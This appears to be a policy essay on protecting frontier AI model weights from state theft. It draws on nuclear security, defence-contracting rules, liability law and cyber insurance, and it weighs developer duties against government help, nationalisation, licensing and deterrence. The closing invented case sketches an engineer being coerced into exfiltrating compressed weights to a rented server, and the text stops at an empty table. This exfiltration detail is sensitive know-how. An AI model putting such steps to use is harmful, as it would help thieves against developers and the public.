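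The contractor model fits weights better than the nuclear model in one important way, because the state makes its main contribution before an attack, through vetting, inspection and warnings, and the defence does not depend on a force arriving during one. The model also gives officials regular access to the company. Reactor operators get some of this too, but for contractors it is most of what the state provides.

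The draft SL5 standard uses the government's construction rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, but lets the company's own security chief approve the facility. It also replaces government clearance with private vetting, which, according to the draft, may not be good enough against a state's top-priority operation. If government officials took over the approval and the vetting, the arrangement would look much like that of a cleared defence contractor.

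The US government usually cannot classify a developer's weights, because in general it can classify only information that it owns, controls or has had produced for it. It also has less leverage to inspect a developer than a defence contractor, which accepts inspection because it wants the contract, since a developer can earn billions from ordinary customers without one. Congress could require inspections. Senator Mark Warner's office announced a bill in *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026) that would strengthen protection against foreign theft, but his speech did not explain how, or whether officials would inspect anyone.

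Vetting the workforce is harder. Only US citizens can hold personal security clearances, with narrow exceptions, and many technical staff at American developers are not citizens. Thiergart argues that some of them may be irreplaceable, that clearances take too long for the industry, and that strict compartments, in which employees see only what their task requires, would slow research prohibitively. The government could create a faster check that foreigners can pass, but the government would learn less about them, particularly about their lives in countries whose governments will not cooperate.

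In early 2018 Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of data on submarine warfare from a US Navy contractor. The material was highly sensitive, but the company kept it on an unclassified network, where weaker rules applied. For years contractors mostly assessed their own compliance with those rules. The Pentagon began phasing in outside certification in November 2025, with government assessors for the most sensitive programmes. A similar arrangement for AI would have to cover every place that holds a copy of the weights, including the commercial data centres that serve customers, because a thief will look for the copy under the weakest rules.

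### What carries over from reactors

Much of a nuclear operator's role carries over to an AI developer. A state can describe the attackers a developer must stop, as it does in a design basis threat, and send testers with those attackers' capabilities to try to steal the weights. Like a reactor operator, the developer must detect and delay attackers, but it must also do more of the response itself, because only the developer and its data centres can disconnect the machines in time.

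A state would still need to plan for a failed defence, as it does with nuclear sites. After a theft of plutonium, a government closes roads and searches vehicles, but if model weights were stolen, it would have to restrict the thief's supply of chips, warn likely victims and fix the software flaws that the stolen model could find. Much of this would have to be prepared in advance, because the thief could start using the model within days.

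The handover from operator to state would fail for model weights. At a reactor, the state can wait at a distance and take over the fight if an attack is too strong for the guards. Stealing weights seldom involves a fight that the state could take over, and the developer and the government may not learn who the thief was until long afterwards. A state that accepted responsibility for defending against the strongest attackers would have to work against them all the time, often from inside the company, without knowing whether an attack was under way.

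## Who pays for protection above the line, and who is liable when it fails?

At nuclear sites, operators pay for most of the permanent defence, while taxpayers fund the forces that would respond to an extreme attack. Liability is divided differently, so an operator may have to pay compensation for an attack it had no duty to stop. AI developers mostly pay for their own security, and no law specifies who would compensate the victims if a foreign state stole a model and used it to cause harm.

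### Guards, police and gendarmes

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's association, says operators have spent more than $2 billion extra on security since September 2001, or about $31 million for each of 65 sites over more than a decade. The association wants to show how much its members have done, and annual spending on guards cannot be worked out from its figure. The NRC's estimate for a federal guard force implies about $140,000 per guard per year. At that rate, the industry's 5,000 private guards would cost roughly $700 million a year, though private guards are probably cheaper.

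Nobody has a comparable figure for the off-site forces. County taxpayers fund the sheriff, state taxpayers the state police and federal taxpayers the FBI. They would pay for these forces even if there were no reactor nearby, so it is hard to tell how much of the money, if any, goes towards preparing for an attack on one.

In Britain, nuclear operators pay for the police who guard their sites. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary spent £178.7 million in 2025/26, up from £154.1 million the year before, according to the Civil Nuclear Police Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). Part of the increase came from taking over four non-nuclear energy sites. The energy ministry provides some money and also lends the force funds for large purchases. The operators repay these loans over time.

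However, much of the operators' money is public. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Power* (2025) gives the charges for 2024/25 as £57.9 million for nuclear energy, £80.4 million for waste and decommissioning, and £6.0 million for other nuclear sites. Waste and decommissioning made up 56% of the total, and the government has committed to funding the clean-up at the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's sites (*Statement of the Nuclear Decommissioning Funding Account*). The constabulary's funding is therefore exposed to government budget decisions. The Civil Nuclear Police Authority's *CNPA minutes March 2025* (2025) record that a government spending review had put pressure on site operators and affected plans for a new way of funding the force.

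France draws the clearest financial line between the operator and the state. A budget report by the Assemblée nationale put the cost of the gendarmerie platoons at nuclear plants at €74.7 million in 2013, when they had 882 members. EDF reimbursed all of it, including equipment and subsidies for building barracks. In a 2015 written answer, published by the Assemblée nationale as *énergie nucléaire*, the government described the platoons as contractors that deliver EDF's own response to an intrusion. If the situation gets worse, the state adds other gendarmerie units. EDF's agreement covers only the platoons, so taxpayers presumably fund the GIGN and the helicopters that would bring it. But the state has owned all of EDF since 2023, so the division is partly between two public accounts.

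Some French politicians object to the arrangement in principle. In the Assemblée nationale's *Convention entre l'ANDRA et la direction générale de la gendarmerie nationale*, the left-wing deputy Mathilde Panot criticised a similar agreement under which the national radioactive waste agency pays for gendarmes. A police force may find it harder to displease a customer whose money it depends on, but a company that profits from a dangerous plant has a weak claim to free protection.

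### How the Price-Anderson Act shares the cost

The United States settled who would pay for a nuclear disaster before most of its reactors existed. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to have money available for harm to the public, and limits how much they can owe. In 2024 Congress extended it to 2065. It works in three stages:

1. The operator of each large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance.
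2. If the damage exceeds that, every reactor in the scheme owes up to about $166 million, including a 5% surcharge, whichever plant had the accident. The basic payments are limited to about $25 million per reactor per year. With roughly 95 reactors, the first two stages come to about $16 billion.
3. If that is not enough, Congress has promised to take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public, but has set no money aside.

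Operators have never had to make the second-stage payments. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American power reactor, insurers paid about $71 million from the first stage.

The Act covers sabotage but excludes claims "arising out of an act of war", a term it does not define. The scope of this exclusion differs from that of both the design basis threat (DBT), which is based on attackers' capabilities, and the 1967 rule on enemies of the United States, which also covers sabotage in peacetime. The table shows how these rules apply to a release caused by an attack on an American plant whose DBT covers six gunmen.

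| Attackers | Who had the main duty to stop them? | Who pays for harm to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Six domestic extremists | The operator | The operator's insurers, then all reactor operators |
| Thirty terrorists with no state behind them | The government | The operator's insurers, then all reactor operators |
| A foreign air force, during a war | The government | Nobody under the Act, so victims would need special help from Congress |

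In the second case the operator's side pays, although the government had the duty to stop the attack. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator cannot argue in its defence that it was not at fault. This helps victims, who do not have to prove how many attackers there were or whose job it was to stop them. It also means the government can fail in its part of the defence without owing anything under the first two stages.

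### Who gains from a low line?

An operator saves money when the regulator leaves an attacker out of the design basis threat, and the liability scheme does little to offset this. Suppose an attack causes $50 billion of damage to the public. The plant's own second-stage payment would be $166 million, or about 0.3% of the damage, and a plant that wasn't attacked would owe the same amount. The operator would also lose a reactor worth billions, which gives it a much stronger reason to defend the plant than the liability payment does. But most of the harm would still fall on others, so the operator has too little reason to pay for protection against rare, very strong attackers.

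In 2006 the GAO found that industry objections had led NRC staff to change a draft DBT. In January 2009 the staff proposed adding capabilities to the classified part of the DBT, and the proposal failed on a 2–2 vote with one seat vacant, according to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The two opponents' reasons are not public, so the vote is not evidence that money decided the outcome.

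Governments have the opposite temptation, to add attackers to the DBT, because somebody else then pays to defend against them. They can also keep the line low and spend nothing on defending against threats above it. An unfunded promise to deal with thirty gunmen looks the same as a funded one until there is an attack. Belgium did put soldiers and police at its reactors, but even there other police work competed for the same people. A useful test of a government's promise is whether a particular unit has money, staff and training time for it.

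The usual objection to raising the line to correct operators' incentives is that a company cannot meet a requirement beyond its abilities, so it produces documents that make it look as if it does. The regulator then has to accept the documents or shut down every plant.

French experience gives this reply some support. France tightened its rules against sabotage in 2009, but in 2015 the government reported that EDF still had until the summer of 2016 to complete the studies showing that it could handle all the threats it had to consider. The government could penalise EDF only by withdrawing its authorisation to hold or use nuclear material, and it considered that sanction unsuitable for the lapses it commonly found. EDF still made improvements in those years, including better cameras and intrusion detection, so a demanding rule can do some good before anyone fully complies with it. Such a rule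 works better if the regulator can also impose smaller penalties and can tell a plan from a working defence.

### What would SL4 and SL5 cost?

No developer has published what it would cost to protect model weights at SL4 or SL5, RAND's two levels for state attackers, and the existing figures are guesses or cover only part of the work. Anthropic estimated that security would take 5–10% of its employees, but only for ASL-3, which is weaker than SL4. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised that estimate as vague and called for a measurable target for the security itself. Head count is also a poor measure of security quality, because a company could hire many people and still leave the weights exposed.

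In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. He warned that this estimate was not well calibrated. For a company spending $9 billion a year, it would mean $3 billion a year on security, while RAND's SL5 attacker has up to $1 billion for the whole operation. The defender would plausibly have to spend more than the attacker, who needs only one way in.

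The SL5 Task Force, which drafted a standard for this level, wants American developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch to it within six months. Thiergart and colleagues explain that companies must start early on secure buildings and on persuading chipmakers to add hardware protections, since neither can be ready at short notice. Developers therefore have to spend some of the money years before the switch, without waiting for proof of an attack.

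Slower research may cost even more than the buildings. The draft standard would allow only tested and signed code to run inside its weight enclaves, and would require large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media. A company that trains one model across several sites might therefore have to carry updates between them once a day. An engineer who now tries an idea in an afternoon could spend most of that afternoon getting the code approved. Nobody has publicly measured the delay, which would depend heavily on how much of the work needs direct access to the weights.

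Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that trying to stop state thieves is sometimes worthwhile, and that weights in particular are a good target for protection. He disagrees with people who conclude that the effort would slow AI research too much to be worth attempting, though he considers their view reasonable. The draft standard partly reflects his argument by putting the strictest rules around the weights and letting other research continue outside the enclaves.

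### A theft that mostly hurts other people

A developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy and can keep selling the model, though it may lose its lead over competitors, some revenue and its reputation. Others could lose much more. Gekker and colleagues warn that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and distribute the modified version widely, and that a rival state could erase years of a country's technological advantage.

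A simple calculation shows how this affects spending. Assume that a developer has a 10% chance of losing its weights this year, and that the theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. For $500 million it can halve the risk:

- The company's expected saving is 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million, so it loses $400 million by paying for the protection.
- The expected saving for everyone, the company included, is 5% of $22 billion, or $1.1 billion, so society gains $600 million.

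The numbers are invented, but the company would underinvest whenever outsiders bear most of the harm and it cannot charge them for protection. Ladish thought companies had enough incentive to reach SL3, and perhaps SL4 in some cases, but not SL5. If only one company paid for SL5, it would also fall behind rivals that spent the money on research.

Customers and investors could reward the safer company, but they cannot easily identify it. The blog ailabwatch points out that a developer has no simple way to show how secure it is, so each company has reason to suspect that its rivals are cutting corners. Public money would address part of this problem, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. Developers would still have an incentive to call any expensive security the government's job, much as nuclear operators do.

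### Insurers and state-backed attacks

Insurers could charge developers higher premiums for weak security, so developers would pay something for it before any breach. But insurers have been limiting their cover for state-backed attacks. In August 2022, Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups called syndicates sell insurance, told its syndicates to exclude the most damaging of these attacks from standalone cyber policies, starting on 31 March 2023. Lloyd's worried that one attack could cause losses for thousands of customers at once.

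Turk (2024), in *State backed cyber attack wordings*, sorted the market's clauses into seven types and banned or phased out three of them. The others differ greatly in what they would mean for a state that quietly copied a developer's weights:

| Type of clause | What it excludes | Would it exclude the theft? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All state-backed cyberattacks | Yes |
| 2 | State-backed attacks in a war, and others that significantly impair a state | Only if the theft did one of these |
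| 3 | The same as type 2, except for peacetime losses outside the impaired state | Only if the theft was part of a war or impaired the developer's own country |
| 5 | The same as type 2 or 3, but with a test of impairment based on a state's use of force and broad damage to infrastructure | Very unlikely in peacetime |

A theft that disrupts nothing could therefore fall outside most of these exclusions. The insurer might still argue that losing a strategically important model had impaired the country's security, and a government that calls frontier models vital to national security would strengthen that argument. Even if no exclusion applies, cyber policies commonly pay for investigating an intrusion and for some lawsuits, but not for the lost value of trade secrets, which would be the developer's main loss.

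Insurers had little success enforcing the older war exclusions in court. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost the drug company Merck $1.4 billion by its own account. Its property insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. On 1 May 2023, a New Jersey appeals court read those words narrowly and ruled against the insurers, JD Supra reported. The food company Mondelez, which had sued over a $100 million claim from the same attack, settled in 2022, according to United Policyholders.

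Newer clauses name cyberattacks, so disputes are moving towards who carried out an attack and how much harm it did. Lockton's *Cyber insurance* explains that the insurer has to prove that a state was responsible, and usually also that the attack was part of a war or caused a state major harm. After Iran-linked hackers attacked the medical device company Stryker in March 2026, a group claimed responsibility before the US government had formally blamed anyone. Insurance Business' *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* warns that a gap between the two can delay an insurance claim or turn it into a dispute. The Justice Department later stated in court filings that Iran's intelligence ministry was behind the attack, according to the insurance broker James Mula.

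A lawyer quoted in Insurance Business' *Where is the line between war and cyber attack* estimated that at least 48 differently worded versions of the exclusion are in use. Large companies buy cover in layers from several insurers, and some have five or more versions in a single programme. One insurer might then pay for an attack while another refuses.

A theft of weights would be even harder to attribute. Stryker knew at once that it had been attacked, whereas a developer might discover the theft a year later, when the logs are gone. An insurer that cannot identify the thief cannot easily use the exclusion, so a developer may be better covered if the spy is never identified, though it can claim only if it discovers the theft.

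Insurers sell some cover for state attacks, and Lloyd's lets syndicates offer it openly as a separate product. Insurers are much less willing to cover a disaster that affects everyone. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, reports the reinsurer's view that extreme cyber losses by definition exceed what private companies can carry. The nuclear industry had the same problem in 1957, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, but AI developers have no equivalent pool.

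### Who would pay for the damage?

Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals a model and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue the developer for negligence, but it would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the security was unreasonably weak and that the weakness caused the harm. The developer's lapse would have led to the harm only through two deliberate crimes by someone else, the theft and the attack. American courts have long disagreed about liability in a simpler case, in which a driver leaves the keys in a car and a thief takes it and runs somebody over.

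If the developer has published a list of attackers it does not claim to defend against, either side could use it. The developer could argue that it never promised to stop a foreign state and that no company could have done so. The hospital could answer that the developer foresaw the theft and built the model anyway.

Suing the foreign state is even less promising, because it is generally immune in American courts. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by a Maryland man who accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer with spyware. The exception to immunity he relied on applies only if the whole wrong takes place in the United States, and much of this one took place abroad.

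Recent laws add little for victims. SB 53 lets California's Attorney General seek penalties from a developer, but it gives the hospital no compensation. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring reasonable protection of powerful models against "advanced persistent threats", a term that usually means state hackers, and by letting the Attorney General sue over resulting harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

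The AI LEAD Act, introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let people sue developers over defective AI products, but a court might not treat a stolen copy as a product the developer had supplied. Reports of a theft under the FRONTIER Act could give the hospital evidence, but they would not entitle it to compensation. If the Act's final text also overrode state negligence law, the hospital could lose its best claim against the developer.

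The European Union's updated product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026 and do not require victims to prove negligence. But a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that it did not put the product on the market or into service, a defence that would be particularly strong for a model stolen before release.

The hospital's own cyber insurance might not pay either. If the stolen model helped the attackers shut down hospitals across the country, the attack could significantly impair the state, which many of the Lloyd's clauses exclude. The developer's policy might then cover part of the cost of a quiet theft, even if the hospital's policy excluded the much larger damage that followed.

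## How should the duty be divided between developers and governments?

Developers leave determined foreign states off the lists of attackers they plan to stop, and no government has publicly promised to stop those states instead. People who want to close this gap disagree about who should act. Some would force developers to do more, while others want the government to help against the strongest attackers or take over the models. Others would ban models that nobody can protect, or would expect some thefts and prepare for them. Many people combine several of these answers.

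### Require more of the developers

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, too low to stop a capable state. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, responded that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). She also saw a mismatch between how the companies talk about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

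Developers could add much of the missing security without help from a spy agency. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can reach. Some developers already do a little of this. Constantin reports that Meta houses its superintelligence lab in a building closed to other staff, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

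Companies in other industries keep secrets that would be just as easy to give away. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the example of quantitative trading firms in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness* (2024). People at these firms told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms stay ahead.

A legal requirement would also remove much of the competitive disadvantage of good security, because a company's domestic rivals would have to slow down too.

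Aschenbrenner himself doubts that this would be enough against a top-priority operation, and cites a security expert who estimated that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort. A trading firm is a weak precedent for defending against that kind of attack, since few foreign governments would spend years and a billion dollars to steal its trading strategies. Companies could not comply with a rule that required them to protect against such an attacker.

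This objection does not defeat Neuberger's position, because the companies have not yet reached the level at which only a state could help them. Anthropic disputes the assessments on the ground that RAND made them without access to its internal systems. The complaint is fair, but it also supports a requirement backed by inspections, which would give inspectors that access. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with developers as well, so asking more of companies does not rule out helping them.

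### Help above a line

In February 2026, Anthropic said that when it wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it already expected some later safeguards to be "difficult or impossible" for a company to achieve alone. It had hoped that by then governments would see the danger and coordinate the harder measures, but it says this did not happen. It now plans to propose a "regulatory ladder" of policies that become stricter as the risk rises.

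The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* similarly argues that the government must work with developers to protect models that companies use internally and have not released. It argues that the theft of these models is the greatest danger to the United States.

The most detailed plan for the government's share comes from IFP, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. This is the national sprint towards SL5 proposed by Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study of weight security. The White House would coordinate it over two to three years, in five areas:

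| Area | Main proposals | Agencies involved |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the code that developers rely on, rewrite insecure parts, and prove mathematically that programs behave as intended | NSA, CISA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| Hardware | Share anti-tamper technology, trace every component to its maker, and perhaps stockpile critical parts | DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department |
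| Staff | Screen people with sensitive access, limit what they can copy, and give them a way to report threats | CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Buildings | Study the feasibility of an SL5 data centre, build small pilots, then build at full scale | The Defense or Energy Department |
| Operations | Hold mock attacks every quarter, and collect and share intelligence on threats to AI | NSA, Cyber Command, the CIA and other intelligence agencies |

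IFP estimates a cost only for the full-scale data centres, at "tens of billions" of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. The pilots would come first, and would run finished models without training new ones. In an emergency, they could also house a model whose dangers were discovered only after training. That is a sensible precaution, because developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it.

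The aim is to give the country the option of SL5, so that research can continue at its present speed but security can be tightened quickly if a model becomes strategically important. Somebody has to decide when a model has become that important, and developers have commercial reasons to think that it has not. IFP leaves open whether the government would require companies to use the new tools, pay them to do so or leave the choice to them. The programme would build much of what a government needs for its part of the defence, but IFP does not specify which attackers a developer would still have to stop by itself.

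The mock attacks would be a large improvement on current practice. Government teams could use unpublished software flaws, break into buildings, deceive staff and start with a real employee's credentials, and they could imitate a foreign intelligence service much better than a private tester can. IFP also wants developers to fix critical weaknesses quickly afterwards. However, the exercises would mainly test the developer and would not show whether American agencies could notice a foreign service preparing the same attack.

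There is reason to doubt that governments could defend developers against state attackers. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. If a developer left the government to deal with every state attacker, nobody might in practice be defending against them.

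Supporters can answer that developers already leave these attackers out of their defences, so even patchy government help would be a gain. IFP expects each of its measures to be useful alone, and a half-finished programme would still produce better screening and chips that are harder to tamper with. Waiting for a more capable government would also delay protection. Arnold (2025) points out in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build.

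### Put the models in state hands

Aschenbrenner thinks government help for developers will not be enough. "No startup can handle superintelligence", he wrote in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), using "superintelligence" to mean AI much smarter than any human. The expert he cites thought that only something like a government project could bring the chance of China stealing the weights below 10%. A state can imprison people who leak secrets, vet staff far more thoroughly than an employer can, and guard a data centre like a military base. In such a project, researchers would work in rooms built for handling secret intelligence, under constant monitoring and with "reduced freedom to leave".

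He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and does not think soldiers would have to take over an office in San Francisco. It might be a joint venture between the government, cloud companies and AI developers, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. He offers this mainly as a prediction, and expected the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. No such project had been announced by early December 2026.

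Later proposals differ in how much the government would take. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the President compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the supply of computing power. If the government's project took most of the chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, and the government would not need to nationalise any company. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) would use the same Act to take the companies from their owners without paying for them. His main concern is who should hold power in a democracy, so theft by foreign states plays little part in his case. An obvious difficulty would be that the Constitution requires compensation for property taken for public use.

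Many people fear the government's power more than the companies'. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every technological revolution brings calls for far-reaching political control in the name of safety or security. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, argues that somebody will hold this power anyway, and that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. He thinks a chief executive with a superintelligence would face no comparable restraint.

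The reply is least convincing about the generals. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with AI no longer needs their cooperation. A single government project would give that leader the best available AI and leave no rival developer with anything similar. Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved partly for this reason, but strict secrecy would make it harder for Congress to oversee the project.

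The other objection is that states also fail to keep secrets. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's security record is imperfect. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says American officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching several agencies' systems, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI.

The F-35 fighter is a closer comparison, because private contractors built it under government security rules. Jeffrey Ladish recounts in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the United States spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone. Chinese hackers still stole many of the plans by breaking into less secure companies and moving from them to others. The case is stronger evidence against a loose joint venture with dozens of suppliers than against a single closed site.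 But a single site would put the best models and research in one place, where one well-placed traitor could reach more of them.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that the state does not need to own a technology to keep an advantage in it. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, but governments mostly just buy them. These comparisons don't help much with theft, because how a power station works is no secret and nobody can steal one by copying a file. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a national security contest helps bring about the dangerous race Aschenbrenner predicts. If a rival government took his essay as a guide to American plans, it would have a strong reason to step up its spying.

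### Do not train what nobody can protect

One way to prevent a model from being stolen is not to build it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and, if necessary, halt it. They also called for governments to require "information security measures robust to state-level hackers". Anthropic's policy similarly once required the company to stop training certain models if it could not secure them.

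A developer would need this kind of licence before training a model. It would have to predict what the model could do, show which attackers its defences could stop, and let government testers try to breach them. The regulator could then approve the training, allow it only in a more secure data centre, or refuse it. Nuclear law follows roughly the same order, since a power company has to submit a security plan before it gets a licence to operate a reactor.

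The US government already holds back some models, although no public law requires a licence. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that the NSA's reviews of unreleased models go further than the public knew. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Axios compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and could not establish why the government keeps it quiet.

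Blocking a release does little to prevent theft, because the model stays on the developer's servers. The administration came closer to preventing theft when it asked developers to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress in this area, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

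Refusing a licence to train a model has two practical problems. Before the model existed, the regulator would have to judge whether it would cross a danger threshold, and Anthropic found that its tests often could not establish this even for a finished model. The harder problem is that an American licence does not bind a Chinese developer. Aschenbrenner foresaw a choice between building a model that China could steal and waiting for better security while China caught up.

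Supporters of licensing can reply that the first option gives no lasting lead either. If a rival can copy a model soon after it is finished, the developer has spent billions to advance both countries. This is a good answer when theft is likely and the rival is far behind. It is much weaker when the rival could train a similar model within a few months, because a pause would then give up the lead and only briefly delay the rival from gaining the same ability.

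### Deter, or limit the damage

Some people conclude that no developer or government can reliably keep a determined state out, or that trying would cost too much. They would focus instead on making misuse dangerous for the thief or less harmful to everyone else.

The best-known proposal for deterrence is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would try to stop a rival from using AI to gain permanent dominance. It would first spy on the rival's project and sabotage it covertly, then attack it openly with cyber weapons, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. In their view, neither side would dare to race for a monopoly because each could wreck the other's project, a stalemate they call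 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want weights secured to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, but their strategy implies a different attitude to theft by a rival power. A state that steals weights to catch up may be preserving the balance that the strategy relies on. A perfectly sealed American project could even be dangerous, because a frightened rival would have to guess how close the project was to success. Hendrycks and his co-authors also reject a Manhattan Project for AI, partly because rivals would notice it and respond.

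Critics, including the analyst Peter Wildeford and the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons. A government can see a missile launch, but it may not be able to tell whether a rival is a month or three years from superintelligence. Sabotage might only delay the project, and bombing a data centre could start a war. Hendrycks replied, in an article with Adam Khoja, that deterrence can work without a precise red line. That was partly true in the Cold War, but a government could still strike because of a false alarm.

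The strategy is less useful for deterring theft, because a threat to retaliate against a bid for dominance gives an intelligence service no reason to refrain from stealing model weights.

Limiting the damage from a theft does not require catching or deterring the thief. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that dangerous abilities spread even without theft as they become cheaper to reproduce. She called the time between a frontier model first gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer", and proposed using it to prepare society.

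On 2 December 2026, for example, the NSA told operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics from older encryption. If everyone switches in time, a spy who later steals a model that can break the older kind will gain much less from it.

The main difficulty is that the developer's safeguards no longer constrain someone who has stolen the model. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo concludes that there is "almost nothing to stop" the thief from misusing it. Toner's approach can partly address this because it relies on the defences of likely victims, which the thief does not control.

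Those defences cannot cover everything. Faisal reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. New encryption will not protect messages they have already copied. A hospital can install a software update within days, but a vaccine against a new virus takes months. Preparing for theft therefore works best against hacking and worst against biological weapons.

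### Where the answers part

Much of this disagreement is about whether anyone can reach SL5 in time. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish thinks the problem needs no fundamental discoveries, but he also cites RAND's suggestion that some of the research could take five years. That would mean 2029 if the work had started when RAND published its study in 2024. In 2025 Thiergart warned that the United States was not on track even to have the option of SL5. Models valuable enough to be a top-priority target for theft may already exist, and a data centre that opens in 2029 will not protect them. Until SL5 is available, even its firm supporters therefore have to choose between holding some models back and preparing for their loss.

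Time also matters because security slows research. Situational Awareness dismisses this cost at the national level, on the ground that a country is better off keeping progress at 90% speed than having all of it stolen. That depends on how well the security works. Suppose the United States leads by 12 months, and a theft would erase the lead. Security measures slow research by 10% for two years, which costs 2.4 months and leaves a lead of 9.6:

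- Without the measures, the chance of theft is 50%, and the expected lead is 0.5 × 12 = 6 months.
- If the measures cut the chance to 20%, the expected lead is 0.8 × 9.6 ≈ 7.7 months.
- If they cut it only to 45%, the expected lead is 0.55 × 9.6 ≈ 5.3 months.

All of these figures are invented, and the calculation ignores the harm that other thieves could do. It still shows why people who agree about the danger can disagree about whether strict security is worth the delay, since they may differ on whether it would stop a determined state.

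People also disagree about the state, which can be competent without being trustworthy. The encryption episode is evidence that the government can be competent. According to Constantin, the companies told officials what they had found, and the NSA warned the public sooner than even the companies expected and published specific guidelines. The same report gives less reason to trust the government, because nobody outside can judge its reasons when it rejects models in secret. Somebody could reasonably want the NSA to test every developer's defences but not to own the models. Custody requires a government that is good at keeping secrets and unlikely to abuse what it keeps, which is a much higher standard than mock attacks and warnings require.

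Another dispute is whether developers told to stop everything up to SL3 would do nothing about SL4. Drawing the line there does not by itself change what a developer would lose in a theft, so a company with good business reasons to go further would still have them. It might nevertheless stop at SL3 if it expected the government to catch whoever got past it, or if the law shielded it from lawsuits once it had met the standard. Legislators can remove the second reason by not granting the shield. The first is harder to remove, because a promise of government protection is useful only if companies believe it.

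If governments don't specify which threats AI developers must defend against, the developers decide for themselves, as Anthropic did. A government standard could demand more than the companies' own, and testers could check whether each company met it. The danger is that officials would require only what the companies already do, which would mainly give the companies an excuse not to do more.

### One recruited engineer

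An invented case shows what the five answers would mean in practice. An engineer with a clean record joins a frontier developer. Two years later a foreign intelligence officer, posing as a consultant, pays him for harmless advice, then threatens his parents, who live in the officer's country. The engineer has legitimate access to the weights of an unreleased model. He compresses the 2-terabyte file to 125 gigabytes and starts sending it to a rented server in Ohio at 10 megabits per second, a transfer that will take about 28 hours. Meanwhile an American agency has intercepted a message about an unnamed new source "in an AI company". The same officer has also approached an engineer at a second developer.

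The table infers the division of work from each position, since none of the proposals goes through such a case.

| Position | Who vets him? | Who detects the operation? | Who halts the transfer? | Who attributes it? | Who warns the second developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
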